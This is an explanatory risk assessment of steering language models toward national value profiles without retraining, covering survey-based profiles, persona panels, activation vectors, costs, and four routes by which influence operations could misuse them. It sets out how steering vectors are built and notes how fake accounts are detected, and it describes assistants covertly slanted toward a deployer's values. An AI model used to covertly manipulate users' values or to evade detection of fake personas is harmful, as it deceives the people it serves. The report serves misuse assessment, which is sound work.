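# Judging the Misuse Risk of Cheaply Steering AI Models Toward Cultural Value Profiles

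## What cultural value profiles, steering and influence operations are

A cultural value profile describes what the people of a country, or of one age group within it, typically value. Researchers usually build profiles from survey averages. Developers of language models can use a profile to move a model's answers toward those typical of a chosen country. Doing this while the model runs, without retraining it, is called training-free steering. Researchers devise these methods to help people whom the models' default values serve badly, but the methods might also help someone write covert propaganda for a foreign audience.

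### From survey answers to a map of countries

Most of these profiles rest on the World Values Survey (WVS), an academic research programme that began in 1981. National teams interview representative samples of people face to face, ask them about 250 questions, and put the answers in an open database, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *World Values Survey*. The interviews come in waves several years apart, and the latest complete wave ran from 2017 to 2022. Together with a sister survey, the European Values Study, that wave reached more than 156,000 people in 92 countries or regions, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. An eighth wave is due to finish in 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey*.

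The World Values Survey asks "How important is God in your life?", and respondents answer on a scale from 1 (not at all important) to 10 (very important). IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), an entry in the data catalogue of the International Household Survey Network, lists how many of the 1,191 people who answered in Czechia in 2022 chose each number, from the 360 who chose 1 to the 74 who chose 10. The average of their answers is 4.2. For Puerto Rico in 2018, the counts in IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024) give an average of 9.3. Researchers then adjust such raw averages by giving slightly more weight to respondents from groups that the sample under-represents and slightly less to those from groups it over-represents.

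Countries differ widely on this question. In the 24 countries compared by King's College London's *Belief, faith and religion* (2023), the share of people who answered 8 or higher ranges from 8% in China to 99% in Egypt, with the United Kingdom at 23% and the United States at 57%. A country's average also doesn't show how answers are spread within it. Only about one Czech respondent in fifteen answered 4, the whole number closest to the Czech average, while three in ten chose 1.

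The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed ten of the survey's measures into a map with two axes. The vertical axis runs from traditional values at the bottom to secular-rational values at the top. It is based on the God question and on questions about abortion, national pride, respect for authority and the qualities children should learn at home. The horizontal axis runs from survival values on the left, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values on the right, which give more weight to tolerance, participation and quality of life. It is based on questions about happiness, trust in other people, signing petitions, homosexuality, and the choice between national goals such as fighting rising prices and protecting freedom of speech. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Inglehart's values* gives the wording of all ten measures.

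To place a country, researchers first have to make a ten-point question comparable with a four-point one. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, do it in the standard way:

score = (country average − average of all respondents) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread. Daryani and colleagues then flip signs where necessary, so that a higher score always means more secular or more self-expressive. The low Czech figure for God, for example, moves Czechia up the map. They take the plain average of the scores on each axis, which reduces the ten averages to two coordinates. Other researchers calculate the two coordinates by using a statistical procedure to weight the questions.

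On the finished map, rich countries sit toward the upper right and poor ones toward the lower left, though religion and history also pull countries into clusters such as Protestant Europe or Latin America. Countries' relative positions change slowly. Inglehart and Welzel (2010), in *Changing Mass Priorities*, report correlations of 0.92 and 0.95 between one wave and the next on the two axes, where 1 would mean that the ordering and relative spacing of countries had not changed. They also defend using national averages, because nationality predicts basic values better than education, income, region or sex does. University-educated Chinese, for example, hold basic values quite distinct from those of university-educated Japanese. Inglehart and Welzel do not extend this claim to individuals, and write that an individual Italian can fall anywhere on the map. This matters a great deal for persuasion,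 which acts on individuals.

Profiles also go out of date. Daryani and colleagues recount that several former Soviet states moved back toward survival and traditional values after the economic collapse of the early 1990s. They compared four language models from 2026 with two decades of survey data and found that the models placed most countries near their latest surveyed position but several years behind it.

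### Why developers want to steer

Asking a language model the ten questions without naming a country gives it a place on the map too. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) did this with five OpenAI models in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, which they later extended to newer models. They told each model to answer as an average human being and varied the wording to check that it made no great difference. All five landed near the English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. GPT-4o, the newest, was 0.20 map units from Finland and about 4 from Jordan, Libya and Ghana.

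Later work has confirmed the direction of this lean but weakened confidence in its exact size. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put the same questions to twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including the Chinese ones, all landed in its self-expressive half. Yet changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative could shift a model by as much as 2.4 units, about GPT-4o's average distance from the countries in the test by Tao and colleagues. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that a model answering as a "typical person" fell elsewhere, among the Catholic countries of Europe. It is therefore safe to call the default Western, but not specifically Finnish.

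The lean also shows up when people ask for advice. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) reports an audit of three leading models' responses to ten personal dilemmas set in ten countries. Overall, the advice was too individualist compared with WVS data, and the gap for Nigeria was more than twice the average. For Japan, however, the advice was more collectivist than the survey supports, which the audit attributes to old stereotypes about the country.

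Researchers have not settled why the lean exists. Tao and colleagues suggest English-language prompts, lopsided training data and the values of American development teams as possible causes. Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that training data explains it, because Chinese models trained on large amounts of Chinese text still scored on the self-expressive side. But they asked all their questions in English, so they cannot rule out that the language of the questions caused the lean.

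Whatever the cause, the default has practical consequences. Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, give the example of a hospital assistant that helps a family decide how much risk an ageing parent should take. The question has no factual answer, so the model tends to answer from its default preference, which the family has no way to see. The obvious remedy is to retrain the model on local material, but they point out that the countries furthest from the default generally have the least computing power, the least access to the companies that sell the models and the least data about their people's preferences. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* cites a review of more than 1,800 training datasets in which creators from Africa and South America accounted for under 0.2% of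 the total.

Steering is attractive because a developer needs only a finished model and a public survey. But Dao-Sy and colleagues note that the World Values Survey data they use cover about 66 countries and territories, which leaves out many of the places with the greatest need.

### Weights, activations, scores and prompts

A language model is a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. The model converts the text it is given, called the prompt, into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. The intermediate results are called activations and, unlike the weights, they differ with every prompt.

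The stack's final output is a score for every token (a whole word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software turns these scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again for the next one.

An example from Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, makes the scores easier to picture. They took a WVS question about the importance of religion and rewrote it as a workplace decision: a company may replace religious holidays with elective ones, and the model must support the change (option A) or oppose it (option B). They then ignored whatever the model might go on to write and read only its scores for the letters A and B. The probability of A, out of the two, is

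P(A) = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

where e is about 2.718. With a score of 2 for A and 1 for B, this comes to 73%. If someone raises the score of B by 1 before the software picks, the probability falls to 50%, and the model now favours neither side.

That small intervention is a crude form of steering. Actual steering methods change the prompt, the activations or the scores, but not the weights.

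How a developer releases a model determines which parts of it other people can access. With a closed model, such as Claude or the GPT series, the company keeps the weights on its servers, and outsiders send prompts and receive text, sometimes with a few of the scores. With an open-weight model, such as the versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma that Dang and colleagues used, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines, and read and alter its activations and scores.

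### Influence operations and the idea of uplift

An influence operation is an organised attempt to shape opinion while hiding who is behind it. A ministry that runs a signed advertisement abroad is doing ordinary public relations. If it pays for a "local" news site with invented journalists, it is running an influence operation, even if every article is true.

Microtargeting means using data about a narrow group or a single person to choose or write a message for them. Steering toward a national profile is much coarser. The profile might combine the answers of about a thousand people into one description of a whole country, and it contains no information about the particular person who will read the message. Profiles of age groups are slightly narrower.

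Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with a tool than with the best alternative already available. The comparison is essential, and people often leave it out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a propaganda team writes its messages with an ordinary chatbot and that 20 of every 1,000 readers change their minds. The team switches to a steered model, and again 20 in 1,000 change their minds. The steered model writes effective propaganda, and its uplift is zero, because the team already had a tool just as good. If 22 readers had changed their minds, the uplift would be 2 in 1,000, or 0.2 percentage points. (Percentage points are the unit for differences between shares: a move from 50% to 52% is two percentage points.)

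The right comparison for a steered model is with what the team could easily have used, which may be better than what it does use. Suppose a second team persuades 10 readers in 1,000 with clumsy machine translation, but could persuade 20 with the ordinary chatbot and 22 with a steered model. Steering accounts for only 2 of the 12 extra readers, because the team could have gained the other 10 with the chatbot. Lower cost can also be uplift, since a tool that persuades no better but halves the price of each message lets a team with a fixed budget send twice as many.

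Papers on steering mostly measure how much closer it brings a model's answers to a country's survey data, often using the same model without steering as the baseline. A propagandist probably wouldn't start from that baseline, since adding a country's name to the prompt takes almost no effort. Dao-Sy and colleagues include written country descriptions among their comparisons, which is nearer to what an assessor needs. Even so, a closer match to a country's survey answers doesn't show that the model can persuade people there.

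An assessor therefore has to judge how much more someone running an influence operation could achieve with training-free steering than with the tools already available to them.

To answer this question, an assessor has to understand how steering works, what access it requires, and who might misuse it and why. The assessor then needs to measure how much control steering adds beyond a well-written prompt, and whether messages that match an audience's values persuade more people than other messages do. Evidence from real influence operations shows what limits them in practice, and the spread of open-weight models affects which users a company can still stop. With this information, the assessor can estimate how many more people a steered campaign would persuade, and decide which safeguards, including any limits on publication, are worth their drawbacks.

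## How a model is steered toward a country's values without training

Methods of steering a model without training require different levels of access to it, which determines who can use them. Anyone with a chat window can write a country profile into the prompt. A persona panel requires access to the scores the model assigns to a set of possible answers. Activation steering requires the ability to change the model's intermediate numbers while it runs.

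### Describing a country in the prompt

The shortest prompt only mentions a country, and it can take several forms. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 questions based on the World Values Survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. In one version they simply asked each question in a language spoken in the country. In others they told the model that its user came from the country, told it to answer as a person from there, or asked it to predict how such a person would answer.

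These wordings set different tasks. A model told only that its user is Egyptian has no instruction to answer differently, but a model asked to predict an Egyptian's answer has to use what it has learned about Egypt. For three of the four models, asking for a prediction brought the answers closest to the survey. A developer who has tried only one wording therefore doesn't know how close prompting can bring a model's answers to the survey.

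Longer prompts state the values explicitly. Dang and colleagues take a country's average on each of the ten questions behind the cultural map, find the answer option closest to that average, and copy its wording into a description. Their Vietnamese profile describes "Minh", who is very proud of his nationality, would never sign a petition and thinks people need to be very careful in dealing with others. Rounding each average to a single answer loses a lot of information, especially where a population is divided, as Czechs are over the importance of God.

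It is also easy to make mistakes in the profiles. The same set describes a Dane who is "Not very happy" and a Mexican who is "Not at all happy", although both countries usually score high in surveys of happiness. A reversed answer scale would explain both descriptions. A faulty profile makes a steering method look better than it is by comparison, so anyone who compares a method with "a prompt" should read the prompt first.

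A written profile can influence anything the model produces, from a one-letter answer to a long article, because the model treats the profile as part of the text it has to continue. This method works on both closed and open-weight models.

### A panel of personas and the model's scores

A persona is a prompt that tells the model to answer as a particular kind of person. Dao-Sy and colleagues argue that a single persona reflects whichever person the prompt's writer had in mind and tends to shift the model's answers too far. Earlier research found that personas shift a model's moral decisions more than the same characteristics shift people's. Their method, DISCA (Disagreement-Informed Steering for Cultural Alignment), instead uses several personas and averages the results, much as a pollster surveys several people. They tested it mainly on crash dilemmas, in which a self-driving car can spare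 only one of two groups and the model must answer A or B.

The panel starts from the individual answers in the World Values Survey. A program sorts a country's respondents into those under 36, those from 36 to 55 and those over 55, and averages each group's answers on ten topics, including religion, trust in strangers, national pride and tolerance. A fourth profile averages the whole country. The program then rescales each average to run from 0 to 1:

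rescaled average = (average − lowest possible answer) ÷ (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

On a four-point question about national pride, an average answer of 3.4 becomes (3.4 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each quarter of that scale has a stock phrase, and 0.8 is in the top quarter, so the persona gets the phrase expressing the most pride. The persona's ten phrases fill a template of under 200 words in the country's language.

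These personas are not written by hand, which keeps a writer's stereotypes out of them, but the panel can be less varied than one might expect. The four American personas share eight of their ten phrases. The oldest is prouder of the country than the others, and the youngest is slightly less strict on contested moral questions.

To steer one decision, the software runs the model on the dilemma without a persona and then with each of the four personas. Each time, it subtracts one option's score from the other's to get a gap. It repeats this with the options in the opposite order and combines the results to cancel out any tendency to choose the first option. It also divides the gaps by a fixed number for each type of dilemma, because dilemmas about species and gender produce larger gaps than the rest.

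#### The averaging step

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gap without a persona is 1.0, and that under the four personas it is −0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. A positive gap favours the first option. The panel's average is

(−0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.6) ÷ 4 = 0.2

The formula that turns two scores into a probability needs only their gap, here divided by a number T:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap ÷ T))

T is the temperature, and lower values make the model's choices less random. At a temperature of 1, reducing the gap from 1.0 to 0.2 lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.55. At the temperature of 0.5 that Dao-Sy and colleagues use, the same change lowers it from 0.88 to 0.60. At both temperatures, the model is still more likely to choose the first option, as it is under three of the four personas, but by a much smaller margin.

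Moving all the way to the average is not always wise. If the four gaps lie far apart, their average might be well off the country's true preference just by chance. Dao-Sy and colleagues prove that, when each persona's gap equals the true gap plus independent random noise, the best fraction of the step to take is

best fraction = D² ÷ (D² + V ÷ N)

D is the distance from the unsteered gap to the true one, and N is the number of personas. V is the variance of the noise, which measures how widely the persona gaps scatter. In the example, V is about 0.11. If D were 0.8, the best fraction would be 96%, so the software should go nearly all the way. If the persona gaps were five times as far apart, the best fraction would be 47%.

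The developer can't use the formula directly, because D depends on the country's true preference, which they don't know. The assumption of independent noise is also optimistic, since all four gaps come from the same model. So the rest of DISCA imitates the formula's behaviour with quantities the software can calculate.

#### The refinement and the gate

In the refinement, the software searches near the average for a point that doesn't serve any persona badly. It draws 128 random nudges to the average, in two batches of 64, and checks how each would affect every persona. A persona gains if the nudged gap is closer to its own gap than the unsteered gap was, and loses if it is further away.

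In the example, a nudge that lowers the result from 0.2 to 0.1 brings it closer to the persona at −0.2. But the result is then 0.5 away from the persona at 0.6, while the unsteered gap of 1.0 was only 0.4 away, so the software counts this as a loss for that persona. It weights a loss 2.25 times as heavily as a gain of the same size, a ratio that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated from people's choices between gambles. It combines the personas' scores with a similar score for closeness to the panel's average, which carries 70% of the weight. The refinement is a weighted average of all the nudges in the batch, with far more weight on those that scored well.

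Each batch produces its own refinement, and the gate compares the two:

share kept = e^(−(difference between the two refinements)² ÷ 0.04)

If the two batches give refinements of 0.02 and 0.12, they differ by 0.1, and the software keeps 78% of their average, or about 0.055. If they differ by 0.4, it keeps only 2% of the average. This mostly removes refinements that result from chance in the sampling.

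This machinery matters less than its share of the algorithm suggests. On the two models for which Dao-Sy and colleagues logged every step over three runs, the typical refinement that passed the gate was at most 1% of the panel's average. Most of the steering comes from the averaging and the running country estimate.

Before using that estimate, the software blends it with the unsteered gap, which gets more weight when a few nudges dominate the weighted average. With 90% of the weight on the panel, the example gives 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.28. Adding the refinement of 0.055 brings the total to about 0.34.

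#### The running country estimate

The last step carries information from one decision to the next. After each dilemma, the software updates a single number for the country:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest result

For the first 50 dilemmas it only collects. After that it blends the estimate into every answer, with a weight that grows as the number of finished dilemmas, t, increases:

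weight on the estimate = 1 − e^(−(t − 50) ÷ 100)

After 150 dilemmas, the weight is 0.63. If the running estimate is 0.5 by then, the final value in the example is 0.63 × 0.5 + 0.37 × 0.34, or about 0.44. At DISCA's temperature of 0.5, this gives a probability of 0.71, compared with 0.88 for the unsteered model and 0.60 for the panel's average alone.

The weight reaches 0.93 by the last of the 310 dilemmas for a country, so the answer depends far more on earlier dilemmas than on the current one. The estimate also pools dilemmas about age, gender, fitness and the number of lives. This suits a long test of similar questions, but is much less suitable for a product if users ask one question at a time about unrelated things. For such cases, Dao-Sy and colleagues suggest making the estimate in advance.

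#### What the panel can steer

DISCA adjusts a model's choices between given options. When a question has more than two options, the software averages a list of scores instead of a single gap, and it leaves out the running estimate.

Free text has no fixed options, so the model first writes five short passages, one without a persona and one under each of the four personas. The software calculates how probable each passage is under each of the five prompts, then chooses one by the same kind of averaging. It never edits the passage, which the model wrote from an ordinary prompt, so anyone with a chat window could get a similar one by pasting in the persona. Someone who wants messages rather than decisions can therefore use the scores only to select a draft.

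DISCA needs little data. It uses the survey's public files and no examples of how people in the country resolve such dilemmas. For countries the survey doesn't cover, a developer can write the personas by hand, though Dao-Sy and colleagues did not test this in their main experiment.

Access is the tighter constraint, since a closed model may not return the scores that DISCA needs. Without them, a developer could ask the same question many times and count the answers, but the calls quickly become expensive. If the true probability of an answer is 55%, its share of 100 attempts will usually fall between 45% and 65%. One DISCA decision involves ten prompts (five, each in two orders), so even this rough estimate takes 1,000 calls.

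### Adding a direction to the activations

To steer through the activations, a developer first has to find out which change in them corresponds to, say, more secular values. Dang and colleagues work this out from their two-option dilemmas, such as the one about religious holidays. They run the model on a dilemma followed by its secular answer and record the activations at each layer. Then they do the same with the traditional answer and subtract. Both texts contain the same dilemma, so much of what has nothing to do with values cancels out. The average difference over many dilemmas is the steering vector, v:

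v = average of (activations with the secular answer − activations with the traditional answer)

While the model runs, the software adds a multiple of this vector to the activations:

new activations = old activations + α × v

The number α (alpha) sets the steering strength. In a layer with only two activations, if one dilemma gives a difference of (0.4, −0.2) and another gives (0.2, 0.0), then v is their average, (0.3, −0.1). With α at 0.5, the software adds 0.15 to the first activation and subtracts 0.05 from the second, whatever the prompt. Real layers have thousands of activations, but the arithmetic is the same.

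Dang and colleagues add the vector at only four layers because they expected that changing every layer would make the text less coherent. They tried each layer separately at a strength of 0.2 and kept the four that changed the answers most. In the version of Qwen they used, these were layers 16 to 19 of 36.

Each steering vector represents a direction along one axis of the cultural map and contains nothing specific to a country. A negative strength, α, pushes the model the opposite way. To match a target country, Dang and colleagues set aside some dilemmas, tried a range of strengths on them, and kept the one that put the model closest to the country's surveyed position. They stopped at 0.6 because beyond that the model hardly moved any further on the map and its text became less fluent.

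#### Mixing vector and prompt

A vector can also work together with a written profile:

new activations = activations with the country profile in the prompt + α × v

Dang and colleagues tried two versions. In the first, v is the general vector described earlier, so switching to a new country requires only a new profile and a new strength. In the second, they put the country profile in front of every dilemma while building the vector, which produces a separate vector for each country but requires repeating the extraction each time. On average, combining the prompt and the vector brought all three of their models closer to the survey than either did alone.

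A third method uses contrasting instructions specific to the country. As a comparison for DISCA, Dao-Sy and colleagues instructed a model to answer as someone with the country's typical values, and separately as someone from that country with the opposite values. They subtracted the activations under the second instruction from those under the first and added the result at a single layer.

#### One vector for each value

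Two axes describe what people care about only coarsely, and more recent methods use a separate vector for each of a dozen or more values. In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built vectors for twelve "Chinese Social Values", including harmony, patriotism and the rule of law. The Chinese Communist Party has promoted the same twelve since 2012 as the "core socialist values", and the list does not come from a survey. Steering can therefore target the values a government would like people to hold, which may differ from the values they do hold.

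Their calculation resembles that of Dang and colleagues, except that they divide each vector by its length, so that all the vectors start with equal strength, and use the layers where the activations for the two kinds of answer are furthest apart. They also add a gate that applies the vector only if its cosine similarity to the activations before steering exceeds a threshold. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The gate is meant to keep steering from affecting answers to unrelated questions, such as one about a recipe.

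Two further methods appeared in November 2026. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) steer a model toward one person's values. They use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, such as security, tradition and achievement. A 57-item questionnaire measures how much each value matters to a person compared with that person's own average. They built each steering vector from about 137 pairs of contrasting answers.

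Adding all 19 vectors at once would be pointless, since most questions touch on only a few values. So a second language model first rates how relevant each value is to the question, as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the software multiplies:

priority = importance to the person × relevance to the question

Suppose tradition has an importance of 0.8 and is fully relevant, while security has an importance of 1.2 but is only partly relevant. Their priorities are then 0.8 and 0.6. If no other value has a higher priority, the software adds the sum of the vectors for these two values at every token while the model writes a few sentences of advice. In the main version, the prompt also names the two values, along with relevant values that matter less to the person. Poole and Jahanbakhsh don't apply this to countries, but the same arithmetic would work with a national average in place of one person's profile.

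The second November method shows how much a vector depends on the examples used to build it. In *VIAS*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) wanted models to follow 21 organisational values, such as confidentiality and innovation. They first contrasted responses that upheld all the values relevant to a situation with responses that violated them all. The vectors for different values were almost identical, with average cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.94. Each mostly captured the difference between complying and not complying.

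VIAS (Value-Isolating Activation Steering) narrows the contrast. The model responds to the same situation twice, first with all the relevant values in its prompt and then with one missing. Another model judges both responses. VIAS keeps the pair only if the second response no longer follows the missing value and both responses still follow at least half of the others. Of roughly 2,965 candidate pairs for each steered model, it kept between 384 and 803. The resulting vectors overlapped much less, but they still did not control each value independently.

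National profiles may have the same problem. A contrast between someone with a country's typical values and someone with the opposite values changes all the values at once, so the vector might partly represent something more general than that country's values.

All the vectors so far come from differences between recorded activations. A developer can instead start from an arbitrary vector and keep adjusting it until the model gives the desired answers. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on 20 values in *Steering Geometry* and found that they steered about equally well. But only the vectors built from recorded differences reproduced the relations in Schwartz's theory: vectors for compatible values pointed in similar directions, and vectors for conflicting values pointed apart. As a result, steering toward one value also strengthens compatible values and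 weakens conflicting ones.

Activation steering acts on every token as the model produces it, so it can shape free text directly, whereas DISCA can only choose between finished drafts. But to use activation steering, someone must be able to change the model's activations. In practice this requires an open-weight model, unless the company that runs a closed model does the steering itself.

### What steering costs

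| Method | Access needed | Preparation | What it can steer | Extra computing in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written country profile | Text only | Survey averages turned into a paragraph | Choices and free text | Reading a longer prompt |
| Persona panel (DISCA) | Scores for each option | Individual survey answers turned into four personas | Choices; selection among drafts | About 3.7 times the time per decision |
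| Activation steering | Activations | Contrasting answers, then a choice of layers and strength | Choices and free text | Almost none |
| Fine-tuning, for comparison | Weights | Example responses and a training run | Choices and free text | Little or none |

Dao-Sy and colleagues timed DISCA on Phi-4, a model with 14 billion weights, using a single H100, a graphics processor (GPU) common in AI data centres. A steered decision took about 0.085 seconds and an unsteered one 0.023. The ten prompts don't take ten times as long because the GPU processes them in two batches. For a million decisions, the totals are

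steered: 0.085 × 1,000,000 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 24 GPU-hours

unsteered: 0.023 × 1,000,000 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 6 GPU-hours

At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour for an H100, this costs about $70, compared with $20. A developer can reduce the difference by using the panel only where it is likely to matter. In a separate test on social norms, Dao-Sy and colleagues sent the panel only the half of the questions on which the unsteered model was least certain. This saved 46% of the computing time and kept all of the improvement.

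These figures are for choosing between A and B, so they don't give the price of a million messages. To steer a passage of text, the model must write five drafts instead of one, and the software must then score each draft under five prompts.

Activation steering adds almost no computation when the model runs. In the smallest model that Dang and colleagues used, changing four layers takes about 12,000 additions per token, compared with around 3 billion multiplications for the model itself. Most of the computation happens beforehand, and it is also modest. All their experiments, on three models and four countries, took about 18 hours on T4s, an older and much weaker type of GPU. Poole and Jahanbakhsh put their whole study, which included fine-tuning, at about 24 GPU-hours and $900.

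The contrasting examples can cost more than the computing. Xu and colleagues spent about $5,800 on 86,400 items in six languages, with people checking both the originals and the translations. Dang and colleagues used only 600 English dilemmas, which a language model drafted and they selected by hand, and built the vectors from half of them.

Fine-tuning is the usual point of comparison, and it is cheaper than the case for training-free methods might suggest. A common technique called LoRA leaves the original weights as they are and trains a small set of additional ones. Mittal and colleagues did nine such training runs, three on each of three models, with roughly 2,000 examples per run. On one GPU the whole set took about 6.4 hours, including evaluation, which is some 43 minutes per run. (Their steering experiments took about 150 GPU-hours, but two thirds of that went on judging responses,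 and it covers many variants, so it is not the price of making one vector.)

A fine-tuned model then runs at close to its normal speed, while DISCA adds about 0.06 seconds to every decision. After about 40,000 decisions, DISCA would have used as much extra GPU time as one of these training runs. The comparison is rough because the GPUs differed and Phi-4 is about two to four times the size of the fine-tuned models. The training runs also clearly improved only one of the three models. Still, over a million decisions, saving GPU time is no reason to prefer DISCA to fine-tuning.

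Steering without training doesn't always require less data. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used the same contrasting pairs for their vectors and their fine-tuning, though they had a language model lengthen the answers for fine-tuning. Mittal and colleagues had each model write its own training examples and kept those that a judge model approved. Written profiles and persona panels do need less data, because they require a public survey but no example answers. They are also easy to adapt to another country by changing some of the text.

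Activation steering has less of an advantage because anyone who can change a model's activations on their own machine can usually fine-tune it too, often with the same examples. An estimate of how much activation steering adds for such a person therefore has to compare it with fine-tuning as well as with a good prompt.

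## Who might misuse steering, and four ways it could help them

Steering helps a propagandist only if it gives them something they lack and can't easily get another way. A ministry with a thousand employees lacks different things than a student with a laptop, so an assessment has to start with the actors.

### Five kinds of actor

A state media body, such as a national news agency that publishes abroad, has money, writers and time, but foreign readers usually don't trust it or never see its work. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* notes that Chinese propaganda has historically struggled to generate engagement outside China. Some operators respond by hiding the source. Two operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, one from Russia and one from Iran, relied on a front think tank and fake journalists. A steered model might make state media sound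 less foreign, but it can't provide an audience.

Commercial influence firms run campaigns for paying clients, often governments. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) describes a crowded Chinese market in which thousands of public offices buy software to monitor online opinion and often to direct commenters. The firms have steady clients, plenty of social media data and, more recently, open-weight models such as DeepSeek's R1, but they are short of people with good foreign-language skills. One of them, GoLaxy in Beijing, also had limited funding and trouble creating fake personas on Facebook. Similar firms exist elsewhere, such as Russia's Social Design Agency.

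A domestic campaign, such as a party or a politician's staff, already speaks the language and knows the voters, so it would learn very little from a national average. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) report in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* that many commentators worry more about domestic influence operations than foreign ones. That concern may be justified, but it isn't a reason to worry about steering in particular.

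A lone operator has a computer and a free model, but no staff, few accounts and no audience. Goldstein and colleagues give two early examples. A researcher fine-tuned a public model on messages from the forum 4chan and then posted more than 30,000 generated messages there. A medical student submitted machine-written comments to a public consultation on Medicaid in Idaho, and volunteers later couldn't tell them from human ones. Both picked places where anyone can post, so neither had to build an audience.

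A company or government that deploys a chatbot doesn't need fake accounts, because users come to it. It controls the prompt and usually the weights. It may not disclose the values it has built in. Its main constraint is that users may leave if they find out.

### Four routes from steering to harm

#### Fitting messages to an audience's values

Suppose a foreign government wants readers in a traditional, security-minded country to support a trade agreement. An article about stable jobs and family incomes might persuade more of them than one about individual freedom. A model steered toward that country's value profile might emphasize jobs and incomes without being told to.

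Steering matters here only if the steered article suits readers better than one the same model writes with a good country profile in its prompt. The better fit also has to change more minds, which isn't guaranteed. Finally, the writer has to learn something new from the profile, so this route helps a foreign actor more than a domestic one.

A randomised experiment in the target country would test whether steered messages change people's opinions, and whether they do so more than messages from a well-prompted model. Researchers would randomly assign participants to read a steered message, a message from a well-prompted model or an unrelated text, then compare their opinions. Experiments on value matching that don't involve steering can test only whether messages are more persuasive when they fit the reader's values.

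#### Keeping a fake persona in character

Investigators have sometimes recognised fake accounts by small mistakes, such as a misused idiom or a repeated grammatical error. A language model makes fewer of these mistakes, but it could express values that don't fit the person it is pretending to be. An account posing as a Jordanian grandmother would not convince many Jordanians if its marriage advice reflected Finnish values.

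Steering helps on this route if prompted personas drift back toward the model's default during long exchanges, steered ones drift less, and somebody notices the difference. Researchers could test the first two conditions by having native speakers read long conversations without knowing which method produced them. The third is more doubtful. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) explains that detection generally relies on suspiciously similar activity across accounts, which a persona's values don't hide. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) suggests treating excessive consistency as a warning sign, so a persona that never drifts could be easier to catch. To show that steering helps, researchers would therefore also need to know how long the accounts stay up, which only the platforms can measure well.

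#### Trying messages on a simulated audience

Operators of influence campaigns have long tested material on one platform before spreading it to others. With a model that answers like the target population, they could compare hundreds of drafts before publishing any. DISCA, the persona-panel method, seems better suited to comparing drafts than to writing them, since it steers choices between given options.

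The simulated audience would have to rank messages much as the real audience does, and more accurately than an ordinary prompted model. Matching survey averages isn't enough. A model can exactly match the average Czech answer on God's importance, 4.2, and still be useless for predicting which argument would persuade the three in ten Czechs who answered 1.

Researchers can test this without running a campaign. They would take messages whose effects on people in a country are already known, have each simulation pick the best one, and look up that message's effect. Suppose a message picked at random shifts opinion by 1.5 percentage points, the prompted model's choice by 2.0 and the steered model's choice by 2.2 (these numbers are invented). Simulation with the steered model then adds 0.7 points over a random pick, but only 0.2 of those points come from steering. An actor who can already watch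 how real users respond might gain even less.

#### Giving users an assistant with slanted values

Families who consult the hospital assistant described by Dao-Sy and colleagues can't see which preferences shape its advice. A deployer could exploit this by steering an assistant toward values that suit the deployer, such as the twelve Communist Party values that Xu and colleagues built vectors for.

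Two conditions have to hold. Users must gradually adopt the slant in the advice they receive, or at least act on it. Steering must also be cheaper, more effective or harder to notice than the deployer's alternatives, such as fine-tuning or a hidden instruction in the prompt. Researchers could test the first condition by randomly giving people a slanted or an ordinary assistant for some weeks and comparing their views and decisions. For the second, auditors could examine assistants slanted by each method and report how often they detect the slant.

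Only whoever runs the assistant can use this route. Others have to influence what it reads, and steering doesn't help them do that. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes leaked plans by the Social Design Agency for a network of Wikipedia-style sites and phony think tanks, meant partly to influence chatbots.

### Why some researchers are worried

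The modern version of the worry dates to a workshop in October 2021, where researchers from Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory met with other experts. In the resulting forecast, Goldstein and colleagues predicted that cheap text would draw more actors into propaganda and give an advantage to hired firms that automated their writing. They also predicted better messages from propagandists who "lack linguistic or cultural knowledge of their target". A cultural value profile might supply that knowledge.

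Goldstein and colleagues left open whether models adapted for influence operations would work better than general ones. They thought that fine-tuning a leading model was feasible for any state and many firms, but perhaps not for most individuals. Since then, the time needed to adapt a smaller model has fallen to under an hour on one GPU. Training-free steering takes even less compute for anyone who already has the vectors.

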